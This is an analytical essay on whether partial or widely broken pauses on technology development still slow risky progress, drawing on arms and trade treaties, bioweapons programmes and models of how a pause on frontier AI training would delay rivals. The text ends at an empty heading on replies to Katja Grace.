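# Whether partial or widely violated pauses on technology development still slow risky progress

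## What counts as a partial or violated pause, and what counts as slowing?

A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary halt or limit on developing a technology. It may rest on a voluntary promise, a contract or a law. Governments have tried limits on warships and missiles, scientists have tried them on some kinds of experiment, and in 2026 AI developers tried them on parts of their own work. Such pauses rarely bind everyone who could continue the work, and participants often break them. Scholars of treaties have long studied whether such pauses still slow anything, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines a broken pause and slowing.

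The Washington Naval Treaty, in force from 1923, limited the warships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. It let a party convert a battle cruiser into an aircraft carrier of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers Lexington and Saratoga came out closer to 36,000. Japan's cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that arms control scholars agree this was the most ambitious arms control treaty ever and also the one with the most compliance problems. The violations alone don't show whether the treaty slowed the naval race. Even with an oversized cruiser, Japan may have ended up with a smaller fleet than it would have built without the treaty.

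### How a pause falls short

A pause can be incomplete in three ways. Some capable actors may never join, as India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some participants may join and cheat. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) notes that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its whaling data to appear within international catch quotas. The rule may also leave open another route to the same capability. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers, but it allowed both sides more submarine-launched missiles and did little to restrict improvements in quality.

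A *partial pause* leaves out some capable actors or some routes. A *violated pause* is one that its own participants break, openly or in secret. Many pauses are both. Counting violations misses the growth that a partial pause allows, because outsiders break no promise, and neither do participants who move their effort to an uncovered route. For example, SALT II permitted a 40 percent increase by 1985 in land-based missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. Downs and colleagues calculate that, with the cruise missiles it also allowed on bombers, the total number of nuclear weapons could grow by 50 to 70 percent without any violation.

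### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is the degree to which those under a rule do what it requires. Effectiveness is the change in outcome compared with what would have happened without the rule. A rule can have high compliance and little effect, or low compliance and a large effect, so compliance is a poor measure of effectiveness, though people often use it as one.

The whaling treaties are again a good example, because for most of their history they set total quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Official figures show nearly perfect compliance, but Raustiala finds almost no desired change in behaviour. The former Soviet states met the requirements of many environmental treaties because their economies had collapsed and pollution fell with output. As the legal scholar Timothy Meyer (2014) points out in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, the Kyoto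 Protocol on greenhouse gases measured cuts against 1990 emissions, so the same collapse had given Russia huge reductions before it ratified.

A widely violated rule can still change behavior. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, yet speed limits appear to hold speeds down. Montana came close to testing this when it replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably. Most residents drove much as before, but the share of motorists above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the opening months, most of them from out of state. The limit had been restraining a small, fast minority. This matters for technology because the date of a dangerous invention depends on the fastest actor and hardly at all on the average one. Raustiala also cites Los Angeles, which failed federal air standards for decades. In the late 1980s the city could exceed the ozone limit on 180 days a year; the official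 estimate for 1999 was under 60. Other causes probably contributed, but few people would conclude from the city's failure to meet the standards that the Clean Air Act did nothing.

Meyer offers several reasons why a rule that people keep breaking can still change what they do. Many treaties punish deliberate defiance but help parties that try to comply and fall short. A party can therefore reduce its penalty by making an effort, which changes its behaviour even if it misses the standard. Some governments join a treaty expecting violations, because membership will put pressure on successors who care less about the goal. Others break a rule to contest its meaning, which still involves taking the rule seriously. These mechanisms suit human rights and environmental treaties, where partial improvement has value, better than they suit a pause if one successful violator is enough to cause the harm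 the pause was meant to prevent.

### Why a spotless record can be a bad sign

States mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and a group of scholars whom Downs, Rocke and Barsoom called the managerial school inferred that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states choose their treaties and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She finds that they make no more mistakes at concerts than orchestras in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that orchestras with less practice choose easier pieces.

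What the board member needed was a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose "depth of cooperation", in practice the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done in its absence. They then show, in a model of two states that each start with a 100 percent tariff, why depth calls for enforcement. Both states gain from cutting tariffs together, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. A state that cheats collects its gain once and then suffers a period of punishment, during which cooperation lapses. In standard notation, the treaty holds if

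D − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) × (C − N)

where C is a state's payoff per period when both comply, D its payoff in the period when it cheats, N its payoff when cooperation has lapsed, T the number of periods of punishment, and δ the weight a state gives to next period relative to this one. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation on the left grows faster than the benefit of cooperation on the right, so T has to rise. With δ at 0.95, a 5 percent cut needs two periods of punishment. The deepest cut that even permanent punishment can sustain is about 37 percent. Beyond that, the parties would cheat whatever the threat.

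So a well-kept treaty without enforcement was probably a shallow one. This argument has weaknesses, some of which its proponents admit. It fails if most international problems are coordination problems, where nobody gains by cheating. A few arms treaties of the late Cold War also made deep cuts with no provision for enforcement. START, for example, reduced the strategic warheads it covered by 40 percent. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was coming to an end, so the pre-treaty trend doesn't show what Moscow would have built. That is plausible, but it removes from the sample the cases that most challenge their argument.

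A demanding pause on a technology that rivals want should attract cheating. The Washington treaty fits this pattern, as it was both the most ambitious pause and the most violated. Violations alone are therefore weak evidence that a pause failed, because they may only mean that the rule constrained someone.

### What "slowing" can mean

"Slowing" can mean three different things. A pause can make a capability first appear anywhere later than it otherwise would have, and *net delay* is how much later. It can reduce the number of actors who hold the capability at a given time. It can also reduce the total amount of activity, meaning how many experiments people run, how many weapons they build, and how much they spend.

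A pause can greatly affect some of the three measures and leave another unchanged. Suppose five companies are working towards the same dangerous capability and a pause binds the four that trail. Spending collapses and one company ends up with the capability instead of five, but there is no net delay, because the leader never stopped. If instead only the leader stops, the capability arrives later, but the other four companies keep working towards it and most of the activity continues. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bomb, so it could not have delayed the first appearance of nuclear weapons. We can judge it only by how many states have them and how many they keep.

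Which outcome matters most depends on the danger. If a single instance of the technology could do irreversible harm, the date it first appears matters most. If the worry is misuse, the number of holders matters more, since each is another chance for theft or malice. If the worry is accidents, the total amount of activity is a reasonable guide. People often disagree about whether a pause worked because they have different outcomes in mind.

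### The missing comparison

Assessing any of the three outcomes requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the pause, and two problems make this difficult. The first is selection, because those who join a pause are often those who would have held back anyway.

The political scientist Jana von Stein (2005) gives the clearest demonstration in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions. Von Stein used yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments far less than other states, but the share of them imposing restrictions began its fall from 70 to 31 percent about four years before they signed. In those four years their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had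 already signed. The Fund encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. Von Stein likens the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. Comparing those who take it with those who refuse then mixes the drug's effect with whatever made people choose it.

Earlier work by Beth Simmons found that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein's correction for selection reduced that to about 13. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. A government that plans to sign may improve its conduct in advance, and that improvement is arguably also an effect of the treaty. They also traced most of the gap between the estimates to other modelling choices, above all the treatment of time. When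 they held those choices fixed, correcting for selection lowered the estimated effect only from about 14 to 10 points in the first year after a country's last restriction. Their objection to the statistics looks sound. Still, competent researchers differed by a factor of two even with one clear promise to study and three decades of data on more than a hundred countries. Technology pauses offer only a handful of cases each, so the method can't support an exact figure for how many years a historical pause delayed a technology.

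The other difficulty is that abandoned technologies leave few records. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, collects examples in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars. His cases include Japan's 250-year restriction of firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, the physicist Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, radiological "death dust" weapons, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. In England, inventors and investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries, without any enforcement, because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Elsewhere, Maas says his list has about 160 candidates, many of which need much more investigation.

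He suspects that the list is too short, because people remember dangerous weapons that were built better than those that weren't, and tend to assume that a dropped project could never have worked. But it is just as easy to count too many cases. The essay attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the idea that petrol cars were more masculine, but weak batteries explain it at least as well. Many of the cases also concern a single country, and a government that cancels a programme has not necessarily delayed the technology for the world. A narrower search, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, looks for cases where concerns such as ethics or risks to other people overcame a large, concrete incentive to proceed. Its page of investigated cases lists only three: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.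 The collections show that restraint happens more often than the idea of unstoppable technology allows, but not how often, since nobody has made a matching list of tempting technologies that people went ahead and built.

### What a pause on AI training would stop

Maas is cautious about AI in particular. Restraint has been easier when a technology took a long programme to develop, with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. These conditions are weak or absent in AI, in large part because of how developers build the systems.

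A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer runs the network on data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the numbers slightly to close the gap, a vast number of times over. Developers usually begin by having the model predict text and other data. They then turn to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the adjustments favour whatever earned a good score. A frontier training run does this at the largest scale, on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. (The *frontier* means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the developers that build them.)

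Such a run has four main inputs. *Training compute* is the number of calculations the run uses. Algorithms are the methods, and *algorithmic progress* means improving them so that developers can reach the same capability with less compute. Skilled staff find those improvements, largely through smaller experiments, and keep the big runs from failing. Data includes text, images, code and practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

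Most proposals for a training pause limit compute, because chips are easier to count than ideas. A typical rule would forbid any training run that uses more than a fixed number of calculations, and some versions would also limit how fast a finished model may operate. The rule would stop the largest new runs, but small experiments, sales of existing models and chip manufacturing would continue unless it covered them too.

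A cap on training compute can fall short in all of these ways. A developer in a country outside the agreement can train whatever it can afford, a participant can hide a run, and anyone can use better methods in a run just below the ceiling. Suppose, for illustration, that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given capability every year. After three years of perfect compliance, a run at the ceiling would produce a model that would have taken eight times as much compute when the pause began, so the capability would arrive without anyone cheating. The pause may still have delayed it. The length of the delay depends on how soon someone would otherwise have made the larger run, and on whether methods keep improving at the same pace when nobody can test them at full scale.

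## How much delay is left when some developers stop and others go on?

Economists who study shared goods distinguish three ways in which separate efforts produce a common result. In the first, the result depends on the total effort, so each factory that stops dumping waste makes the river a little cleaner. In the second, it depends on the weakest contribution, as when a flood comes in over the lowest stretch of a sea wall, however high the rest is. In the third, it depends only on the best contribution, as when ten laboratories look for the same vaccine and one success is enough for everybody.

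The fastest developer still at work determines when a capability first appears. If other developers stop to postpone that date, one that carries on can therefore undo much of the delay their restraint would have produced.

### A rival that takes no notice

Suppose the leading developer stops and a single rival, six months behind, carries on at the speed both had before. The pause then delays new capabilities by the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter. A three-month pause delays them by three months, because the leader restarts while it is still ahead. A two-year pause delays them by only six months, because the rival then reaches the level at which the leader stopped and continues from there. For the other eighteen months, the leader falls behind the rival without delaying anything further.

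The remaining delay depends on how far the developers that stop are ahead of the fastest one that continues, and therefore on who joins the pause. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, but according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the next-longest stay at the top, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed there for about seven weeks. A model's time at the top is a reasonable estimate of how long the field would need to pass a developer that had just released its best work and stopped, though the estimate is too short where a company overtook itself.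 By this measure, one company that pauses alone delays the next advance by weeks.

When a pause covers more developers, those who continue start further behind, so the possible delay is longer. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. By this simple estimate, if every developer of closed models stopped and the open-weight developers continued, the delay would be at most four months. For a pause covering only the United States, the relevant gap is the US lead over China. Epoch AI estimated that lead at an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, using models released up to the end of 2025.

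These figures are less precise than they look. Developers release models every few weeks or months, and a follower's model rarely scores exactly the same as an earlier leading model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that comparing the follower with the nearest frontier model above or below it will overstate or understate the gap. Fitting smooth curves to both series is probably better. Public scores also leave out models that developers use only internally.

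### A rival that learns from the leader

A more serious weakness of the simple case is that it assumes the rival keeps its old speed after the leader stops. Followers progress faster partly because they learn from the leader's papers, models and staff. With nothing new to learn from the leader, they should slow down.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, puts the raw American lead over China at about four to eight months in its August 2026 essay *How to pace the US frontier*. But it argues that much of China's progress comes from algorithms that Americans discovered and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The group estimates that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up.

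The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built a model in which a follower can take that long. Call the capability gap between leader and follower G. The follower advances each month by a + δG, where a is the contribution of its own research and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes. A wide gap leaves a lot to copy and a narrow one leaves little. Once the leader halts, nothing widens the gap any more, and it shrinks at the follower's speed:

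dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Own research removes a fixed amount each month, while diffusion removes a fixed proportion of what is left. If G₀ is the gap at the moment of the halt, the solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower has caught up when G(t) reaches zero. Setting it to zero and rearranging gives e^(δT\*) = 1 + δG₀/a, where T\* is the catch-up time. Gan writes u for δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, so that

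T\* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u)

This still has to be related to the lead in months. A follower that was keeping pace before the halt covered a + δG₀ per month, the same as the leader, so its raw lead to make up was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by that figure leaves an expression in u alone:

T\* / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With almost no diffusion, the ratio is close to one and the follower catches up in about the raw lead, as in the simple case. The ratio rises without limit as diffusion grows. If a six-month lead takes twelve months to close, the ratio is two and u is about 3.9. Then δ is ln(4.9)/12, or about 0.133 a month, and diffusion supplies u/(1 + u), or about 80 percent, of the follower's progress.

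One unit of capability here is the progress each developer made in a month before the halt. The follower starts six units behind. Of the one unit it gained each month, 0.8 came from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. After the halt, it closes the first three units of the gap in just under four months, but the last unit takes almost as long because by then there is hardly anything left to copy. Closing the whole gap takes twelve months. A follower that did all its own research would close one unit a month throughout and catch up after six months.

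The frontier next moves after a twelve-month delay. If the leader still doesn't restart, the follower has nobody left to copy and continues at about a fifth of its former pace, so the delay keeps growing, whereas in the simple case it stopped growing once it equaled the lead. The formula may overstate this growth because it holds the follower's own research fixed. A company that relied on copying would presumably move money and staff into original work once it had nothing left to copy.

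A leader that pauses may resume development rather than fall behind. The AI Futures Project expects that the United States would speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, and concludes that a purely domestic slowdown can gain "at most a year or so".

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that slows down without stopping may be able to buy more than that. Let it advance at a steady speed v. The gap then changes by v − a − δG each month and moves towards the level at which these terms cancel:

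G\* = (v − a)/δ

If the leader's speed, v, is at least as large as a, the speed the follower achieves by its own research, the gap settles at zero or more and the follower never overtakes. If v is smaller than a, the gap settles below zero, so the follower eventually overtakes. Gan calls this the overtaking threshold. To avoid being overtaken, the leader has to match only the speed of the follower's own research, which can be much less than the follower's total speed.

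In the example, the threshold is about a fifth of the leader's old pace. If the leader drops to half its old pace, it stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from six units towards 2.2 and then holds, because the follower has less to copy and also ends up at half pace. The frontier moves at half speed for as long as the leader keeps this up, so after two years it is a year behind where it would have been. If the leader drops to a tenth of its old pace, it loses first place after about 16 months.

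All of this depends on diffusion. Without it, the follower's own research continues at its old pace, so any slowdown by the leader eventually lets the follower overtake it. A leader going at half speed would lose its six-month lead in a year, and the net delay would again be six months.

Even above the threshold, slowing narrows the leader's gap, which leaves it less time if it later needs to stop completely. Once its advantage had fallen to 2.2 units, a leader that halted would stay ahead for a little under seven months, compared with twelve at the outset.

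A rule can't set a developer's speed directly, however. It can set how much compute goes into research, and speed responds less than proportionally to that. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses this law of progress:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here F is capability, K is the developer's total compute and x is the share of it that goes into capability research. The factor φ(F) measures how much the models themselves speed up research, and it rises as they improve. The exponent ε, the research elasticity, is 0.5, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed. Gan assumes this value rather than estimating it from data.

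He applies the law to the time between two milestones, an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that uses half its compute for research takes 18 months to get from the first to the second, a figure from an example by the AI Futures Project. If the developer cuts that share to 25 percent, it takes 22.1 months.

Why so little? Half the research compute gives 71 percent of the speed, because of the square root. That alone would stretch 18 months to about 25. But Gan also assumes that the developer's total compute doubles every six months, and a slower developer reaches each later stage with more of it, which recovers part of the loss. The arrival date T follows from

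e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

where x₀ and T₀ are the original share and arrival date and γ is the growth rate of research capacity, which doubles every year. Deeper cuts bring more delay, but still much less than in proportion. By the same formula, a developer that cuts its research compute by 90 percent arrives after about 33 months. A rule that takes away nine-tenths of the input therefore adds less than the original 18 months to the wait.

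Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, the leader also needs very little research compute to avoid being overtaken. In Gan's full model, where both sides accelerate, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed when the two have the same capability. The leader can match that with 1.7 percent of its normal research compute, so the threshold for being overtaken is about 0.86 percent of its total compute. When Gan sets the research share at 0.5 percent and the safety share at 25 percent, the follower overtakes after about 20 months. At 0.85 percent, just below the threshold, the leader keeps its lead until it completes the stretch in month 46.9, when the follower draws level. That is a net delay of almost 29 months, far more than the year or so that the AI Futures Project expects from domestic slowing. The threshold depends heavily on the exponent,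 and would be about 6.5 percent of the leader's compute if speed rose in proportion to compute.

### How solid is the year?

The twelve months is an assumption in Gan's model. He took both the four-to-eight-month lead and the one-year catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, which offers them as judgements without showing a calculation. He then worked out how much diffusion would make the two figures consistent. This gave him the 80 percent share, which nobody has measured. The formula therefore shows what has to be true for the one-year figure to be right, but can't confirm that figure.

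At one end of the range, where the raw lead is four months and catching up takes twelve, Gan finds that diffusion must account for 94 percent of the follower's progress. At the other end, where the lead is eight months, 58 percent is enough. The following country would discover almost nothing for itself in the first case and do nearly half of its own work in the second.

Suppose instead that the lead really is six months and the follower depends less on the leader than Gan's calibration implies. He recalculated the catch-up time for this case in the full model, where the starting share is 81 percent:

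| Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Catch-up time after the leader halts |
|---|---|
| 81 percent | 12.0 months |
| 61 percent | 9.1 months |
| 41 percent | 7.6 months |
| None | 6.0 months |

Most of the extra time disappears once the follower relies somewhat less on diffusion. A follower that gets three-fifths of its progress from diffusion, still a heavy dependence, needs about nine months. One that uses no diffusion but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, less than the six-month lead itself, because it has more compute than the leader had at the same stage. Rival American companies probably resemble this last follower more than the one in Gan's main example, so a company that pauses alone should not count on diffusion to add much to its few weeks.

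Compute offers a rough check on the Chinese case. The calibration implies that the follower's own research achieves what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of the leader's research compute. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, 23 percent of the roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5. If the ratio were the same for research compute, and Chinese researchers used it equally well, Gan's square-root rule would give a catch-up time of a little over seven months. Comparing Qwen3-Max with xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶, lowers the ratio to 3 percent and raises the catch-up time to about eleven months. Epoch AI labels all three estimates speculative, and a single training run is a poor guide to a company's total research compute. Still, both ratios are above 1.7 percent, which is some reason to suspect that a catch-up time of a year is too high.

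The follower's dependence on diffusion matters more when the pause is long. Gan considers a leader that pauses for 36 months while the follower continues. The follower passes the leader's frozen level, but progresses so slowly by itself that the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, after restarting with the compute it has built up. Without the pause, the leader would have reached it in month 18, so the net delay is nearly 22 months. If the follower did not depend on diffusion, it would repeat the leader's path six months late and arrive in month 24, so the same pause would delay the milestone by six months.

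The table compares followers that differed in self-reliance from the start, so it doesn't show that less diffusion is bad for a pause. When a government or company cuts off a follower that depends on the leader, the follower takes longer to catch up. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Reducing the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as hardware restrictions might, raises it to 13.5 months. The AI Futures Project argues that American developers are far from secure against theft by foreign intelligence services, so using a slowdown to improve security could leave them with a larger lead at the capability levels that matter most.

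## Why would a restriction slow those who ignore it?

A developer that ignores a pause still depends on people who obey it. It may buy their chips, hire their former staff, learn from their models and sell to their customers. Gan's model of catch-up time includes the learning, because its follower slows down once it has nothing new to copy. A violator may also have to hide its work, pay more for equipment and accept smaller profits, and many good researchers may refuse to work for it.

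Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) made an early case for imperfect pauses. She suspected that people worried about AI had a bad mental habit of treating any force above zero as unlimited. They would dismiss a regulation as worthless if it wouldn't stop every dangerous project, and act as if no finite cost could count against the profits from AI. Profits and obstacles are both finite, so a rule can slow a project even if it can't stop it.

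She thinks economic incentives are weaker than people assume, citing penicillin as an example. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial disease was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This shows that a huge benefit doesn't guarantee a huge effort. The example is weaker evidence about AI, because Fleming's contemporaries didn't know that mould would make a good drug, while AI companies already know that their products sell.

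### Fewer ideas to copy

When leading developers stop, followers lose new papers, models and trained staff, as well as proof that a goal is within reach. For a follower with little money, that proof may matter most, because it shows which expensive experiment is worth running.

Around 1940, Leo Szilárd and other physicists tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. According to Grace, authors sent their papers to journals to establish credit for their discoveries, but asked the editors to delay publication indefinitely. Szilárd also suggested offering scientists funding in place of credit and circulating key papers within a small group. The physicists went on working, so any slowing had to come from what they withheld. A developer can therefore slow its followers by withholding results, even without pausing, and a pause that still lets everyone publish loses part of this benefit.

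A pause slows developers who ignore it only if they rely on those who stop. If another active developer can supply the same ideas, the pause has little effect. It can even spread knowledge faster if it leads researchers to join competitors. Suppose a company halts its largest projects and a fifth of its researchers, bored or worried about their careers, move to rivals that are still training models. Those rivals gain years of experience that they could not have got from papers.

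If a few companies hold most of the compute and all of them stop, hardly anyone else can run large experiments, so few new ideas appear for others to copy. If one of them continues, others can copy its ideas instead. Where leading labs already publish little, a pause removes few papers, so it slows followers mostly by reducing what they can learn from the labs' staff and new models. Followers can still distil the models already on sale, but this brings them at most to about the level where the leaders stopped.

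Automated research could strengthen or weaken this mechanism. A follower that uses a leader's models to do research depends on the leader more than one that only reads its papers, so an end to new releases would slow it sharply. But once its own models are good enough to do the research, it can improve them without much outside help. The mechanism is therefore probably strongest before followers have such models of their own.

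### The cost of hiding

A developer that breaks a pause in secret has to organise its work to avoid detection. It may use small, scattered sites, tell each team only what it needs to know, and prefer loyal recruits to skilled ones. It can't ask outsiders to criticise its results. These precautions also make mistakes harder to find.

The best evidence comes from biological weapons programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons* drew on the American and Soviet programmes and smaller ones in South Africa and the Japanese terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo. She found that information and expertise did not guarantee success. Much depended on how a programme organised and managed its people, and secrecy made this harder because it restricted the spread of knowledge.

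The book, in extracts in *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, explains that written instructions contain only a small part of a project's knowledge. *Tacit knowledge* consists of skills that people can't fully write down and usually learn by working together. *Communal knowledge* is spread across a team, so no single member has all of it. Compartmentalisation, or dividing a project so that each group knows only its own part, interferes with both. Tacit knowledge also fades without practice. After the Cold War, for example, the United States lost specialists to retirement and then struggled to reproduce a foam used on Trident missile warheads. Developers that pause can lose skills in the same way, which would slow them when they restart.

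*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book with her reply, gives examples from bioweapons programmes. Iraq started with a reasonably strong group of scientists but soon replaced them with Ba'ath Party loyalists. Aum Shinrikyo moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons and lost know-how in the move. Soviet facilities sometimes falsified results, and the advances of the better ones did not spread to the rest. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, but according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley it still caused these problems by driving every surviving programme underground.

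It is hard to tell how much of the failure to blame on secrecy. The American programme never had to hide a violation of the convention, because President Nixon ended it in 1969, before the convention existed. Yet its results were also disappointing after almost three decades, largely because of poor coordination and low priority. The director of the South African programme was completely free from political and military control, and used that freedom to enrich himself. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that by the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite starting 20 years earlier. It was therefore already inefficient before Moscow had a violation to hide.

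One reviewer, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, asks how a programme as badly organised as the Soviet one accomplished anything. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have protected scientists from interference. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that some directors and politicians found ways around the obstacles, and that the programme still wasted enormous resources. Her case that secrecy hurts research is convincing, but the five programmes differed in too many ways to show how many years of delay it causes.

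Secrecy slows only violators that have a reason to hide their work. A country that never joined a pause can advertise jobs, hold conferences and build in the open, and so can a participant that expects no punishment.

Secret AI development would face some of the same problems. A hidden project couldn't recruit openly or learn from millions of customers, and a large company would have to trust many employees not to talk. But AI companies already keep secrets from one another, so hiding work during a pause would burden them less than it would scientists who are used to publishing openly. Much of their work is also code and data, which are far easier to copy between sites than laboratory skills.

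If AI systems did most of the research, secrecy would probably hinder a project much less. An AI researcher's skills are stored in a file, so a project wouldn't lose them the way it does when a human expert leaves. A secret project could also run thousands of copies and brief each one fully without telling another person. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* questions Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's expectation that the barriers in biology will survive better technology, and there is even more reason to doubt that such barriers will survive in AI.

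### Scarcer and dearer inputs

A violator usually needs equipment that it can't make. If suppliers obey the restriction, the violator has to find another seller, pay a smuggler or use worse equipment. The restriction slows violators most when there are few suppliers and no good substitute.

Frontier AI comes close to meeting these conditions. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain. He says this gives those who want restraint significant leverage. Research on algorithms doesn't provide the same leverage, because it is difficult to restrict in a way that others can verify.

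A pause limits violators' access to chips only if chip makers take part. If compliant developers stop buying chips but chip makers keep selling to anyone, more chips are left for violators, probably at a lower price. Even if chip makers refuse to sell, the full effect takes time because installed chips keep working. And if Gan's square-root rule holds, research will slow by a smaller proportion than the supply of chips falls.

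The effect of a restriction also depends on which developer refuses to stop. If a few companies hold most of the compute, an outsider has to buy many chips to catch up, and a refusal to sell them can hold it back for years. A company in that group already has its chips, so the same refusal would only keep it from expanding. How much the labs publish makes little difference here, except that efficient published methods let a violator do more with the chips it has.

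Automated research makes this mechanism stronger. Human researchers need chips for their experiments, but AI researchers also need chips to run. A company short of chips would then also be short of researchers, and could not make up for the shortage by hiring more people.

### Less money to be made

Developers and their investors spend money because they expect a return. A restriction can lower that return if it closes markets to products made in violation of it, or if it might later apply to companies it doesn't cover now. Projects that were barely worthwhile then lose their funding, and some companies never start.

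Grace mentions vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. The ban didn't apply abroad, but a vaccine is a worse investment anywhere if its maker can't test it in the United States, the largest market for drugs. Grace doesn't try to separate this effect from the scientific difficulty of making the vaccine.

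A partial pause can also increase the return for those who ignore it, because they face less competition. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and has a 50 percent chance of winning a market worth $30 billion. Its expected revenue is $15 billion and its expected profit is $5 billion. If the pause closes a third of the market, expected revenue falls to $10 billion and expected profit to zero. But if rivals also stop, and the chance of winning rises to 75 percent, expected profit returns to $5 billion. If the pause closed less of the market, the violator's expected profit would be higher than without a pause.

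Lower returns therefore most slow companies that need outside money and sell to customers in countries that enforce the rule. They do little to deter a government that wants AI for its army, or a rich company that expects the rule to collapse. In AI, lower returns would probably reduce the number of new companies but barely change when a capability first appears, because the large companies already own most of what they need. If AI systems can speed up research, being first also becomes more valuable.

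### Stigma and career risk

If most of a profession disapproves of some work, people who do it risk their reputations and future jobs. Many then avoid it, including some who see nothing wrong with the work, so a violator has to pay more for less able staff. Grace argues that broad condemnation of AI progress would affect a great many decisions by researchers, companies and legislators, without anyone signing an agreement. A small group who sincerely disapprove may be enough to start such condemnation if others fear criticism for not joining in.

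Grace's best example is human reproduction. Few countries pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, although she thinks it would make them more competitive. This restraint did not require an explicit agreement. China even imprisoned a man who edited the genes of babies. But these technologies disgust many people and promise profits only in the distant future, while chatbots appeal to many people and promise profits soon.

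Stigma works only if violators need people who care what those who disapprove think. It fails where a different community honours the same work, for instance as a patriotic duty, or where the pay is high enough to compensate. Grace reported in 2022 that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of destroying humanity. That belief might make stigma easier to establish, but these researchers stayed in the field despite holding it. She observes that people often accept an argument without changing their behaviour to match.

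When only a few companies control the compute, social pressure has to reach fewer people. Grace guesses that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, but admits that she has little evidence. But labs that publish little may be harder to shame, since outsiders can't easily tell who worked on what. Automation would weaken the pressure further, because a company that needs fewer researchers can more easily do without the ones who have doubts.

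### The replies to Grace

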